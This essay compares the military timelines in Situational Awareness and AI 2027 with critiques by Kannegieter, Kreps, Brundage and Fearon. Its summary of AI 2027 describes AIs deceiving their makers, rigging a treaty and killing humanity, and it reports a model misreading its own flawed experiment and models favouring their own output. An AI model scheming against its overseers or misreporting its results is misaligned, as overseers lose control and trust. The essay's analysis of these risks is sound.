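# Defense and Security Analysts' Criticism of the Military Claims in AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

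## What the two texts claim about military power, and when

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI over the coming decade. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) followed ten months later with a scenario covering much the same years, almost month by month. Both texts claim that AI systems may soon do the work of AI researchers, that progress will then speed up sharply, and that the country with the best systems could overpower any rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Both put the turning point at around 2027.

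Defense practitioners, scholars of war and security commentators have since argued over these claims, sometimes in general terms, without naming the two texts. Much of the argument is about how soon such AI will arrive, how long a new weapon takes to reach the forces that would use it, and whether a few months' head start could matter as much as the forecasters think. The forecasters differ on these questions and give no figures for some of them.

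### The authors and the kind of forecast each wrote

Aschenbrenner had belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in *The New Atlantis*, he says he was dismissed because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company regarded this as a leak. He then founded an investment fund for advanced AI and launched it alongside the essays, which run to 165 pages. He writes in his own voice, both making predictions and arguing that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first, with time to spare. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project of its own by 2027 or 2028. He calls this a descriptive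 claim, meaning that he expects it to happen whether or not anyone likes it.

*AI 2027* has five authors and comes from the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is another former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that anticipated $100 million training runs and export controls on AI chips. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked in AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. According to the *AI 2027* website, they wrote one period, asked what would happen next, and then wrote the following period. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a scenario, and on comments from more than 100 people.

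AI 2027 is a single story that splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Its authors offer it as a prediction and recommend neither branch. They mostly extend existing trends through the end of 2026, but acknowledge that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they depict. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since revised their dates.

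### Terms from AI and from nuclear strategy

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. Aschenbrenner means by it models that are as capable as experts with doctorates and can work alongside people as colleagues. The threshold that matters most to his argument is a model that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Kannegieter (2024), discussing the essays, describes Aschenbrenner's AGI as technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In both texts, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better AI systems, which do the research faster still.

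AI 2027 gives a date for each step toward superintelligence. In its race ending, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. It matches the best human programmer on AI research tasks, but is faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. AI that outperforms people at every cognitive part of AI research follows in August, AI vastly better than the best human researcher in November, and full superintelligence in December. The leading company announces AGI in July, five months before superintelligence.

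Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still fire back after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nuclear powers protect that capability by hiding some missiles in submarines or moving them around on mobile launchers. A disarming first strike destroys or disables the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. As long as no country can be confident that such a strike would succeed, even a much stronger country has reason to avoid war with a nuclear power. A decisive military advantage is superiority great enough to defeat or coerce any rival, so an advantage in tanks, aircraft or hacking is not decisive unless it also counters the rival's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner addresses this problem directly.

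### Aschenbrenner's chain from AGI to dominance

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner forecasts that AI will reach about the level of an expert by the end of 2027 if current trends hold. He compares GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. Between the two, the computing power used in training roughly tripled each year, and better algorithms added about the same again. Models also improved through what he calls "unhobbling", which means releasing abilities they already have, for example by giving them tools or letting them reason in steps. If the trends hold, he expects computing power to grow another 100-fold by the end of 2027, possibly 1,000-fold, and algorithms to add about another 100-fold. He puts the total at around 100,000-fold, enough for another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. One large uncertainty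 he names is that developers are running out of internet text to train on and might stall without new methods.

The next step in *Situational Awareness* (2024) is an intelligence explosion, in which hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research, according to Aschenbrenner's summary on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page for an event where he discussed the essays. He expects this to yield superintelligence about a year after AGI. He argues that whoever has superintelligence will in effect have billions of scientists, engineers and technicians, each smarter than the smartest human, who can work day and night designing weapons.

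Aschenbrenner estimates that superintelligent AI systems would achieve a century of military progress in less than ten years. To illustrate, he replays the twentieth century at that pace. An army that starts with horses, rifles and trenches would have modern tanks within a couple of years, supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and stealth aircraft and precision weapons that can strike undetected a couple of years after that. For the future, he lists hacking good enough to cripple much of an opponent's force, robot armies, autonomous drone swarms and new weapons of mass destruction with a thousandfold increase in destructive power. He thinks the more important inventions would be ones nobody can yet picture.

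Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how much a head start in such a contest would be worth. He reads the war as a fight between armies 20 to 30 years apart in technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it or fell short in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had ample time to dig in, and an attacker would normally want to outnumber a dug-in defender by three or even five to one. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He stresses that the winning equipment was ordinary: guided munitions, early stealth, better sensors, tank sights that worked at night and through dust, better fighter jets and better reconnaissance.

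Situational Awareness concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. The essay does not give the arithmetic, but its other numbers imply it. If a century of progress fits into less than a decade, each calendar year brings more than ten years' worth of new military technology, and a country two or three years ahead would have equipment 20 to 30 years newer.

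Aschenbrenner expects production to multiply the effect. He thinks superintelligence will solve robotics, which would let factories run without human labor and build more factories. He finds economic growth of tens of percent a year plausible and thinks that within a decade at most, the leader's economy would dwarf those of the countries behind it. The leader could then win on quantity as well as quality, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

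Aschenbrenner also suggests that a lead of "mere months" might be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid, because a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI well beyond it. The first superintelligences might suffice on their own, before anyone has deployed them widely and without waiting for robot factories. They could be used to shut down an opponent's military by hacking, to threaten every opposing leader and their families with instant death from smaller drone swarms, or to create new biological weapons. Aschenbrenner marks this claim as more tentative than the one about years, with "plausible" and "perhaps". Elsewhere he drops most of the hedging and calls a lead of months "potentially decisive in military conflict".

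Then come the nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner considers it likely that superintelligence would let its owner remove an adversary's deterrent before the adversary could use it, and he suggests several routes:

- Networks of better sensors, with AI to analyze the data, could find even the quietest submarines now in service, and mobile missile launchers as well.
- Millions or billions of drones the size of a mouse could slip behind enemy lines, locate the nuclear forces and sabotage them.
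- Missile defense could stop whatever survived. He points to Iran's attack on Israel with some 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent, and imagines robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Situational Awareness adds that entirely new science might produce stranger capabilities, such as remotely disabling nuclear weapons. It argues that one side could then destroy the other's military power without taking significant casualties, and that a lead of a couple of years would bring "complete dominance".

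Aschenbrenner acknowledges in one sentence that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow things down, but he does not say what the frictions might be or how much delay each would cause. He immediately responds that a decisive advantage needs no godlike inventions, that a billion superintelligent scientists can do a great deal, and that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". In *IV. The Project* he is more specific about timing, judging that the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and will need wholesale replacement. He expects Washington to be late and clumsy before it moves all at once, as it was before the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant.

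He bases his view of how states would behave on the same numbers. He argues that China can compete because it can build power plants faster than the United States and can steal what it does not invent. If the race is close, neither country would dare slow down to check that its systems are safe, and each would have a strong incentive to strike the other's computing centers before the other gained a permanent lead. He notes that some analysts expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the same year he gives for AGI. He also thinks arms control would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke a treaty could gain an overwhelming edge in months. He would prefer an American lead of about two years. Once China could see that it had lost, Washington would offer not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for a nonproliferation regime.

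### The military events of AI 2027, by date

Aschenbrenner argues from analogy, but in AI 2027 Kokotajlo and colleagues tell a story about two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. China's leaders start merging its best researchers into one national effort and gathering its chips at a single protected site beside a nuclear power station. Party members are already discussing a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

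In late 2026 the Pentagon begins to contract OpenBrain directly for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and the procurement process slow integration. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model called Agent-2. It is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can run at once, which the Department of Defense regards as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. Chinese spies steal the model's weights the same month. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the system. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. They do no serious immediate damage, because China has by then moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to the protected site and cut the site's connections to the outside. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

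In AI 2027, AI is doing most of OpenBrain's research by August 2027, and the mood among the few informed officials is as grim as in the worst of the Cold War. They ask whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack. The actual lead is two months. The White House has the Pentagon plan physical attacks on Chinese datacenters as a last resort, while diplomats outline an arms control treaty that few in government want. In Beijing, hawks urge action against Taiwan, and Chinese overtures about a treaty get nowhere.

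In September OpenBrain's safety researchers circulate a memo on signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. The memo leaks to the press in October, and the government responds by setting up a committee of executives and officials to oversee the company. The committee must decide whether to slow down, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the US continues AI development. China, three months behind in November 2027, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. By mid-2028 a superintelligent successor, Agent-5, has persuaded the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, including the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. China's AI makes the same case about the US in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs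 the construction of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. A footnote lists weapons that Agent-5 might offer, including a fleet of a few thousand undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack together and prevent a second strike. By 2029 both sides have insect-sized drones that poison infantry, new interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. Neither country uses these weapons on the other. The two governments agree to stop the build-up and hand control to a jointly designed AI, but their existing AIs have rigged the deal for themselves, and in mid-2030 the new system kills humanity with biological weapons.

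In the slowdown ending, America loses its lead when OpenBrain goes back to a weaker, more transparent design, and by December 2027 the two countries are level. Cyberattacks have reached a deadlock because both sides have tightened security so much that American operations slow DeepCent by only about 25 percent. Meanwhile, Washington merges the computing power of the leading American companies, which gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent and lets it edge ahead again. In February 2028 its AI presents three strategies: hold back, race until China is beatable, or make a deal. It warns that racing could bring war, possibly nuclear war, but the President chooses to race. Superintelligence arrives in April. By May new factories are building robots, and the Pentagon gets priority for them. Many are drones and missiles, although the robot army is still much smaller than human armies. In July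 2028 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty under which both countries replace their chips, over several months, with ones that can run only a treaty-abiding system. The public version again hides a private bargain, but this one favors the United States. Around 2030 a bloodless, drone-assisted coup brings down the Chinese government.

AI 2027 justifies the speed of its build-up by comparison with the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make tanks and aircraft. It imagines the same thing happening faster because superintelligences manage every step, down to telling individual workers which part to install. America makes about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories could yield 100,000 robots a month, which would then help build better factories. A modern car plant produces its own weight in cars in less than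 a year, so the scenario supposes that a fully robotic economy could double in about a year, and sooner while it can still buy from the human economy. The ordinary world economy takes about twenty years to double.

### Five assumptions about time

The claim that AI will overturn the military balance within a few years contains five separate assumptions about time, and any one could fail while the others hold. For example, AGI might arrive on schedule but the factories take decades, or the factories might be built quickly but submarines stay hidden. The table lists the five assumptions separately. In it, "fielding delay" means the time between inventing a weapon and having trained units that can use it in large numbers.

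| Assumption | Situational Awareness | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027, with superintelligence about a year later | July 2027; superintelligence in December 2027 (race) or April 2028 (slowdown) |
| Size of lead that decides | One to three years; perhaps months if the intelligence explosion is rapid | No figure of their own; officials fear that six months could be enough, and the leads in the story are two to three months |
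| Fielding delay | No separate estimate; older militaries outclassed within "a matter of years", US arsenal probably obsolete by the early 2030s | About a year or less (race); about three months from the new industrial zones to the first robots built for war (slowdown) |
| Speed of industrial build-up | Growth in the tens of percent a year; the leader's economy far ahead within a decade at most | A million robots a month by late 2028 (race) or, as a projection, by mid-2028 (slowdown); robot economy doubles in about a year or less |
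| Time until nuclear deterrents fail | No date; likely for a country with a lead of a couple of years | Never shown; a worry in August 2027 and a list of possible weapons in 2028 |

The two texts agree most closely on when AGI will arrive. AI 2027 gives a more specific and faster timeline for the military build-up, placing in 2028 what Situational Awareness spreads over as much as a decade. In AI 2027, the Pentagon integrates AI slowly in 2026 and then fields whole new classes of weapon within about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this change to superintelligent management and to governments waiving the usual rules. Aschenbrenner doesn't distinguish between when a weapon is invented and when it is fielded, so the delay between the two has to be inferred from his remarks about when older forces become obsolete.

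The two texts differ more clearly on what a lead achieves. Aschenbrenner expects it to bring victory, or terms that the loser cannot refuse. A lead of a few months does not win a war in either ending of *AI 2027*, although the summary page states that the leading country will by default gain a decisive military advantage, and that the race must therefore end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". The lead instead strengthens the American side's position in a negotiation that AI systems conduct, and in the race ending its human owners do not get even that benefit. Aschenbrenner thinks hacking might shut down a whole military, but in *AI 2027* it mostly slows a rival's research. He also expects nuclear deterrence to fail, whereas in *AI 2027* it still holds when the deals are signed, although both sides have spent the preceding months building weapons that might have broken it.

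## Disputes over the arrival date: Lawfare, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage

The military timetables in both forecasts start from AGI arriving around 2027. Trent Kannegieter disputed that date two months after *Situational Awareness* came out, in an article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A year later, the think tank RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published the volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which contains two very different dates for AGI. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, expects something very like it by the end of 2027. Advances in AI since then have settled parts of the dispute.

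### Why Kannegieter thinks the date matters

Kannegieter answers Aschenbrenner by name, almost claim by claim. He had worked as a chief of staff at machine-learning companies and was about to start law school. He asks only whether anyone should expect superintelligence so soon, and does not address whether it could defeat a nuclear power.

He worries about what governments might do if they believed the date. Leaders who think a contest for survival will end within a few years could justify almost anything, and he notes that domino theory helped lead the United States into Vietnam and into supporting coups in Latin America. He mentions nationalizing AI laboratories, limiting the role of foreign researchers and banning some large models. He fears that such steps would stifle the research that could make AI safe. If AGI arrived ten years later, they would be unnecessary, and there would be time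 for safety work and for building trust between rivals. Even then, AGI would come much earlier than AI researchers predicted in a survey he cites. On average, they gave a 50 percent chance of automating complex work such as AI research by 2060, and of automating all labor only in the 2100s.

He regards none of his obstacles as permanent. His claim is that each needs new methods, and that new methods take time.

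### Reasoning and the high-school comparison

Aschenbrenner starts his extrapolation by comparing GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Kannegieter replies that a student can learn to drive and would not make up court cases for a legal brief. If models had a student's general ability, they would already be doing far more of the jobs that students can do. He thinks it is misleading to place models and people on a single scale and then predict the next step from it, because models beat people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

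AI models' abilities are still uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the scores by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But this unevenness was never a very strong objection to Aschenbrenner's dates, because his argument needs a model that can do an AI researcher's job, even if it is hopeless at plenty of others.

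Kannegieter's denial that language models can reason is a more fundamental objection, because AI research consists largely of problems that nobody has yet written up. He cites experiments in which models that had learned "A is B" could not work out that B is A. GPT-4 got at most a tenth of its sums right once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that avoid language so that models can't rely on familiar text, the best model scored 43 percent in July 2024, while people averaged 84 percent. He also discounts a well-known finding that a model had an internal map of the world. He points out that texts mention Dallas with Houston more often than with Hamburg, so correlation alone would place the two Texan cities close together. He thinks models match patterns without learning the underlying rules. If he were right, they could not automate research, and there would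 be no intelligence explosion.

This objection has fared worst, because its practical prediction, that models would keep failing on unfamiliar problems, has not held. According to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzles, and 97.6 percent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Kannegieter had himself chosen ARC as a test of what matters for AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and no training text could have supplied those answers. One can still argue about whether "reasoning" is the right word for what the models do.

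Kannegieter said that scale alone would not be enough and that progress would take further innovation. One such innovation was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which attempts succeed. Aschenbrenner points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, as a guide to training general intelligence. Kannegieter found that the speaker in a talk Aschenbrenner cites warns against this comparison, because every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, while most tasks have no such clear criterion of success.

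Brundage uses the same example a year later and is far more hopeful. He argues that reinforcement learning could take models well beyond human ability in any domain with a source of feedback. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much valuable work has such a source. Results from late 2026 partly support each of them. Models do best in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded leading models on Epoch AI's everyday work by the standards they apply to employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. Given many samples of the group's graphic style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to communicate well, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one.

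### Data, false output and tools

Kannegieter also expects a shortage of data. The analysts he cites gave 2028 as the median date by which developers would run out of good public text. Before then, copyright suits by the New York Times and Getty Images might make some of that text unavailable, and error-filled AI writing might lower the quality of the rest. Much expertise has never been written down, and some experts could not put theirs into words. Aschenbrenner suggests that developers could generate artificial data instead, but Kannegieter asks how they would know what to generate without real data to compare it with.

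So far no slowdown has followed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this, since a model that learns from its own attempts depends less on human text. The predicted exhaustion date is still more than a year away, so the shortage could still slow progress, but it has not done so in the period Kannegieter was writing about. His point about unwritten expertise holds up better, since few people write down knowledge such as a sense of what makes a chart readable.

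Models also hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Kannegieter complains that Aschenbrenner uses the word "hallucination" only once. A research system must build on its own results, so an occasional false statement can ruin all the work that follows. For example, if each step of a project has a 99 percent chance of being right and nobody corrects the errors, a 100-step project has only about a 37 percent chance of being error-free.

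In its account of early scientific work with GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes made up plausible citations, mechanisms or proofs. In a subtler case from October 2026, Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave the other models too small a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra did not hallucinate the failures, but a researcher who trusted the finding would have built on a flaw in the setup, which is the kind of damage Kannegieter had in mind.

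He went too far in concluding that such a system would soon be useless. He also doubted that what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling" would help much, because a model with tools must still know when to use them, and a model that reasons in steps must still choose the right steps. The agents now working in AI laboratories do both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents that fail more than half the time are still useful if someone checks their work.

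These are a company's estimates of what its own products can do, and they cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. People tend to delegate what they expect to go well, so the figures probably overstate the agents' research ability. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs down to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Even heavily discounted, a doubling in seven months makes 2060 look much too late for the automation of AI research. Kannegieter's objection about reliability still counts against the claim that AI can replace researchers, but it no longer counts for much against the claim that AI can speed them up.

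### Kreps and the long approach

Kreps names neither forecast, but she rejects the general idea of AGI as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many domains, especially under uncertainty and when the strategic stakes are high. She thinks governments would find it most useful for prediction. For example, leaders could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to their own economy, before committing themselves.

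Kreps states the 15 to 30 years as an assumption, without deriving it. Much of her argument would hold with a different number, because she is mainly concerned with the years before AGI, when systems with some of its properties already exist and no government is sure what the others have. She draws on the international relations theorist Robert Jervis, who argued that a state that arms to protect itself can frighten its neighbors, who cannot tell whether the new forces are for defense or attack. They assume the worst and arm in turn, until striking first can look safer than waiting. Kreps thinks AI makes this worse because its progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, whereas inspectors can count missiles. She compares the situation to the period from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin,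 Korea and Cuba.

She therefore concludes that a faster approach to AGI could be safer, because it would shorten the period of guessing. She says this depends on governments and rival companies being able to follow each other's progress at least roughly, through published test results, the scale of training runs, audits of hardware or patterns of energy use. She acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival hides may be worse off, and she thinks China in particular might prefer secrecy. She proposes small steps that each side can verify, since neither wants an accidental war.

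Nobody can test a date in the 2040s or 2050s yet, but her account of the approach to AGI fits 2026 rather well. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman declared that AGI had arrived, according to Latent.Space. Two months later Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz. That same month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its employees. All three could try the models themselves. A general or intelligence analyst would find it much harder to judge a rival's secret model.

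This is also a problem for Kreps, who expects the uncertainty to ease once AGI arrives. If informed people cannot agree on whether it has arrived, there may be no moment when the uncertainty eases, and hurrying toward AGI would not bring clarity any sooner. Her condition about visibility is only partly met, because outsiders can follow hardware surprisingly well but have much more trouble seeing what its owners have trained on it. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the computing power for AI shipped since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

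### Brundage and the danger of speed

Brundage prefers to avoid the term AGI because people use it in so many senses. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people can. He deliberately keeps the forecast "digital-only" and takes no position on robots. He also separates what AI can do from what employers and governments will let it do, and expects some demand for human involvement to last long after 2027.

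Brundage gives two reasons for such an early date. One is the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's term for the observation that methods using large amounts of computing power and data keep beating those that rely on human ingenuity. The other is that reinforcement learning, though still at an early stage in 2025, already matched people at much economically important work. Brundage cites neither forecast, but his timing is close to Aschenbrenner's. They disagree about what a country should do: Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race with time to spare, while Brundage thinks such a race makes disaster likely whoever is ahead.

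Brundage's evidence comes from the AI companies' practices. He writes that two years earlier they sometimes held a finished model back for months, but by 2025 outside testers had only days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow a company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. RAND researchers had judged the leading companies to be years away from keeping out the most capable state hackers. Brundage infers that even if the United States keeps its lead, other states will not be far behind, limited mainly by computing power. This matters for the military forecasts because a two-year lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model.

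Brundage thinks military procurement and caution will slow the adoption of AI, but that fear of falling behind will make militaries less cautious. He describes several crises that could follow, including a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a clash before anyone can intervene. To prevent such crises, he wants minimum safety and security standards, ways to verify that countries and companies comply, and incentives to take part. Verification could start with advanced chips, since only a few firms make them and large computing centers are hard to hide.

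### What each would conclude from the other's date

Much of Kreps's and Brundage's advice depends on their arrival dates. If Kreps accepted Brundage's date, the period of guessing would already be nearly over, and racing could shorten it by months at most. The protocols she wants for shared simulations and disclosure would be needed almost immediately. If Brundage accepted hers, standards and inspection would have decades to catch up with the technology, and the case for restraint now would be much less urgent. He says the Cold War became fairly stable only after governments had spent a long time working out the idea of mutual destruction and investing in diplomacy, but Kreps considers many of those years the dangerous ones.

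Kannegieter and Kreps both expect a long wait, but they disagree about whether rivals would use the time well. He welcomes the extra years as time to prepare, while she fears that rivals would miscalculate during them. The editors of the RAND volume see a similar question behind the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage. They think her argument fails if competition makes countries and companies more secretive as they speed up.

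The two authors agree more on remedies than on pace. Both would track computing power, and both want common standards that rivals can check. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shared Brundage's worry about pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules. OpenAI published that appeal alongside an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research.

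### Brundage's forecast with a year to run

Brundage's forecast included some earlier dates that have already passed. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. He was wrong about coding. In October 2026, about ten months after his deadline, OpenAI's agents still failed three times out of four at writing code to serve models. He was closer on mathematics, where the near-perfect FrontierMath score came about eight months late. He also expected AI to transform cybersecurity by the end of 2025. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in late 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. His date may have been too early here too, but he was right about the direction.

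The deadline for his main forecast is the end of 2027. The closest thing to a direct test is work that someone would pay for, and AI systems are still far from doing "almost every" task of that kind. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025 and on 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

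Extrapolating from these numbers can support almost any view. If the rate kept gaining the same number of points each month, it would reach only about 42 percent by December 2027. If it kept multiplying at the same pace, it would pass 100 percent in the spring, which is impossible, so that pace can't last. The results on OpenAI's research tasks look more favorable to Brundage. At a steady gain in points, its agents would complete about 92 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 79 percent of the four-to-eight-hour ones by the end of 2027. Those tasks are small pieces of a researcher's job, though, and the last few percent may be the hardest.

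In Epoch's tests, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82 percent of the standard on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a high index score is a poor guide to how close a model is to doing a job. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which matters a good deal if AI is to supervise AI. However, the best score a month earlier was only 65 percent. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, but an increase of that size suggests that progress has not levelled off. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough on the first try.

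In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on deliberately difficult problems from eleven valuable fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The best model scored 12 percent. Because the problems were so hard, the score is weak evidence about ordinary office work, but it shows that models still cannot solve many problems in the fields closest to an intelligence explosion and to new weapons.

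Brundage also forecasts that computers will do the work more cheaply. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI, and that the heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000. One person may be running many agents at once, so neither figure gives the price of a finished task. A fair comparison would need that price, including the cost of the time people spend checking and repairing the result.

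Aschenbrenner's threshold for 2027, a model that can do the job of an AI researcher, is narrower than Brundage's and may be easier to reach. OpenAI's Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as an automated research intern, and the company still calls people central to AI development. *AI 2027* placed the arrival of its superhuman coder in March 2027, a date its authors have since revised. If an automated intern improves as fast as these agents did between March and October, it could do a researcher's job by the end of 2027. Its progress could also stall on work that requires judgment, and the evidence from late 2026 rules out neither outcome.

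## James Fearon on nuclear retaliation after an AI breakthrough

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Stanford University political scientist James Fearon argues that AI could not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He says his argument does not depend critically on how soon AGI or superintelligence arrives. An early arrival would still worry him, because governments might panic and people might find harmful uses for AI before anyone regulated access to it.

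In a footnote, Fearon cites Aschenbrenner as an example of the claim that AGI could change security as much as nuclear weapons did. He also cites *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that AI could rupture the balance of power. He does not answer either text point by point, but he rejects the claim on which Aschenbrenner's military argument depends, that superintelligence would probably let its owner remove an opponent's deterrent. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI leaves open whether that claim is true. If it is, according to the commentary, the first country with AGI would quickly become the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex much of the globe.

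Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from present-day language models to superintelligence. This makes his task harder, since he has to show that even the most capable AI would fail.

### Limits on what AI can do

Fearon compares much of the debate to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He illustrates this with hypothetical moves and countermoves. If AI could break into an enemy's nuclear command and control, the enemy could air-gap the system, keeping it physically disconnected from outside networks. The AI might then brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon has no answer to that, although he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world. If the AI instead perfected missile defense, the enemy could smuggle small bombs into cities, unless the AI could also catch every smuggler.

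Fearon concludes that if AI could have any power that physics allows, the threats would be endless, no defense would be possible, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race precisely because the winner would gain so much power.

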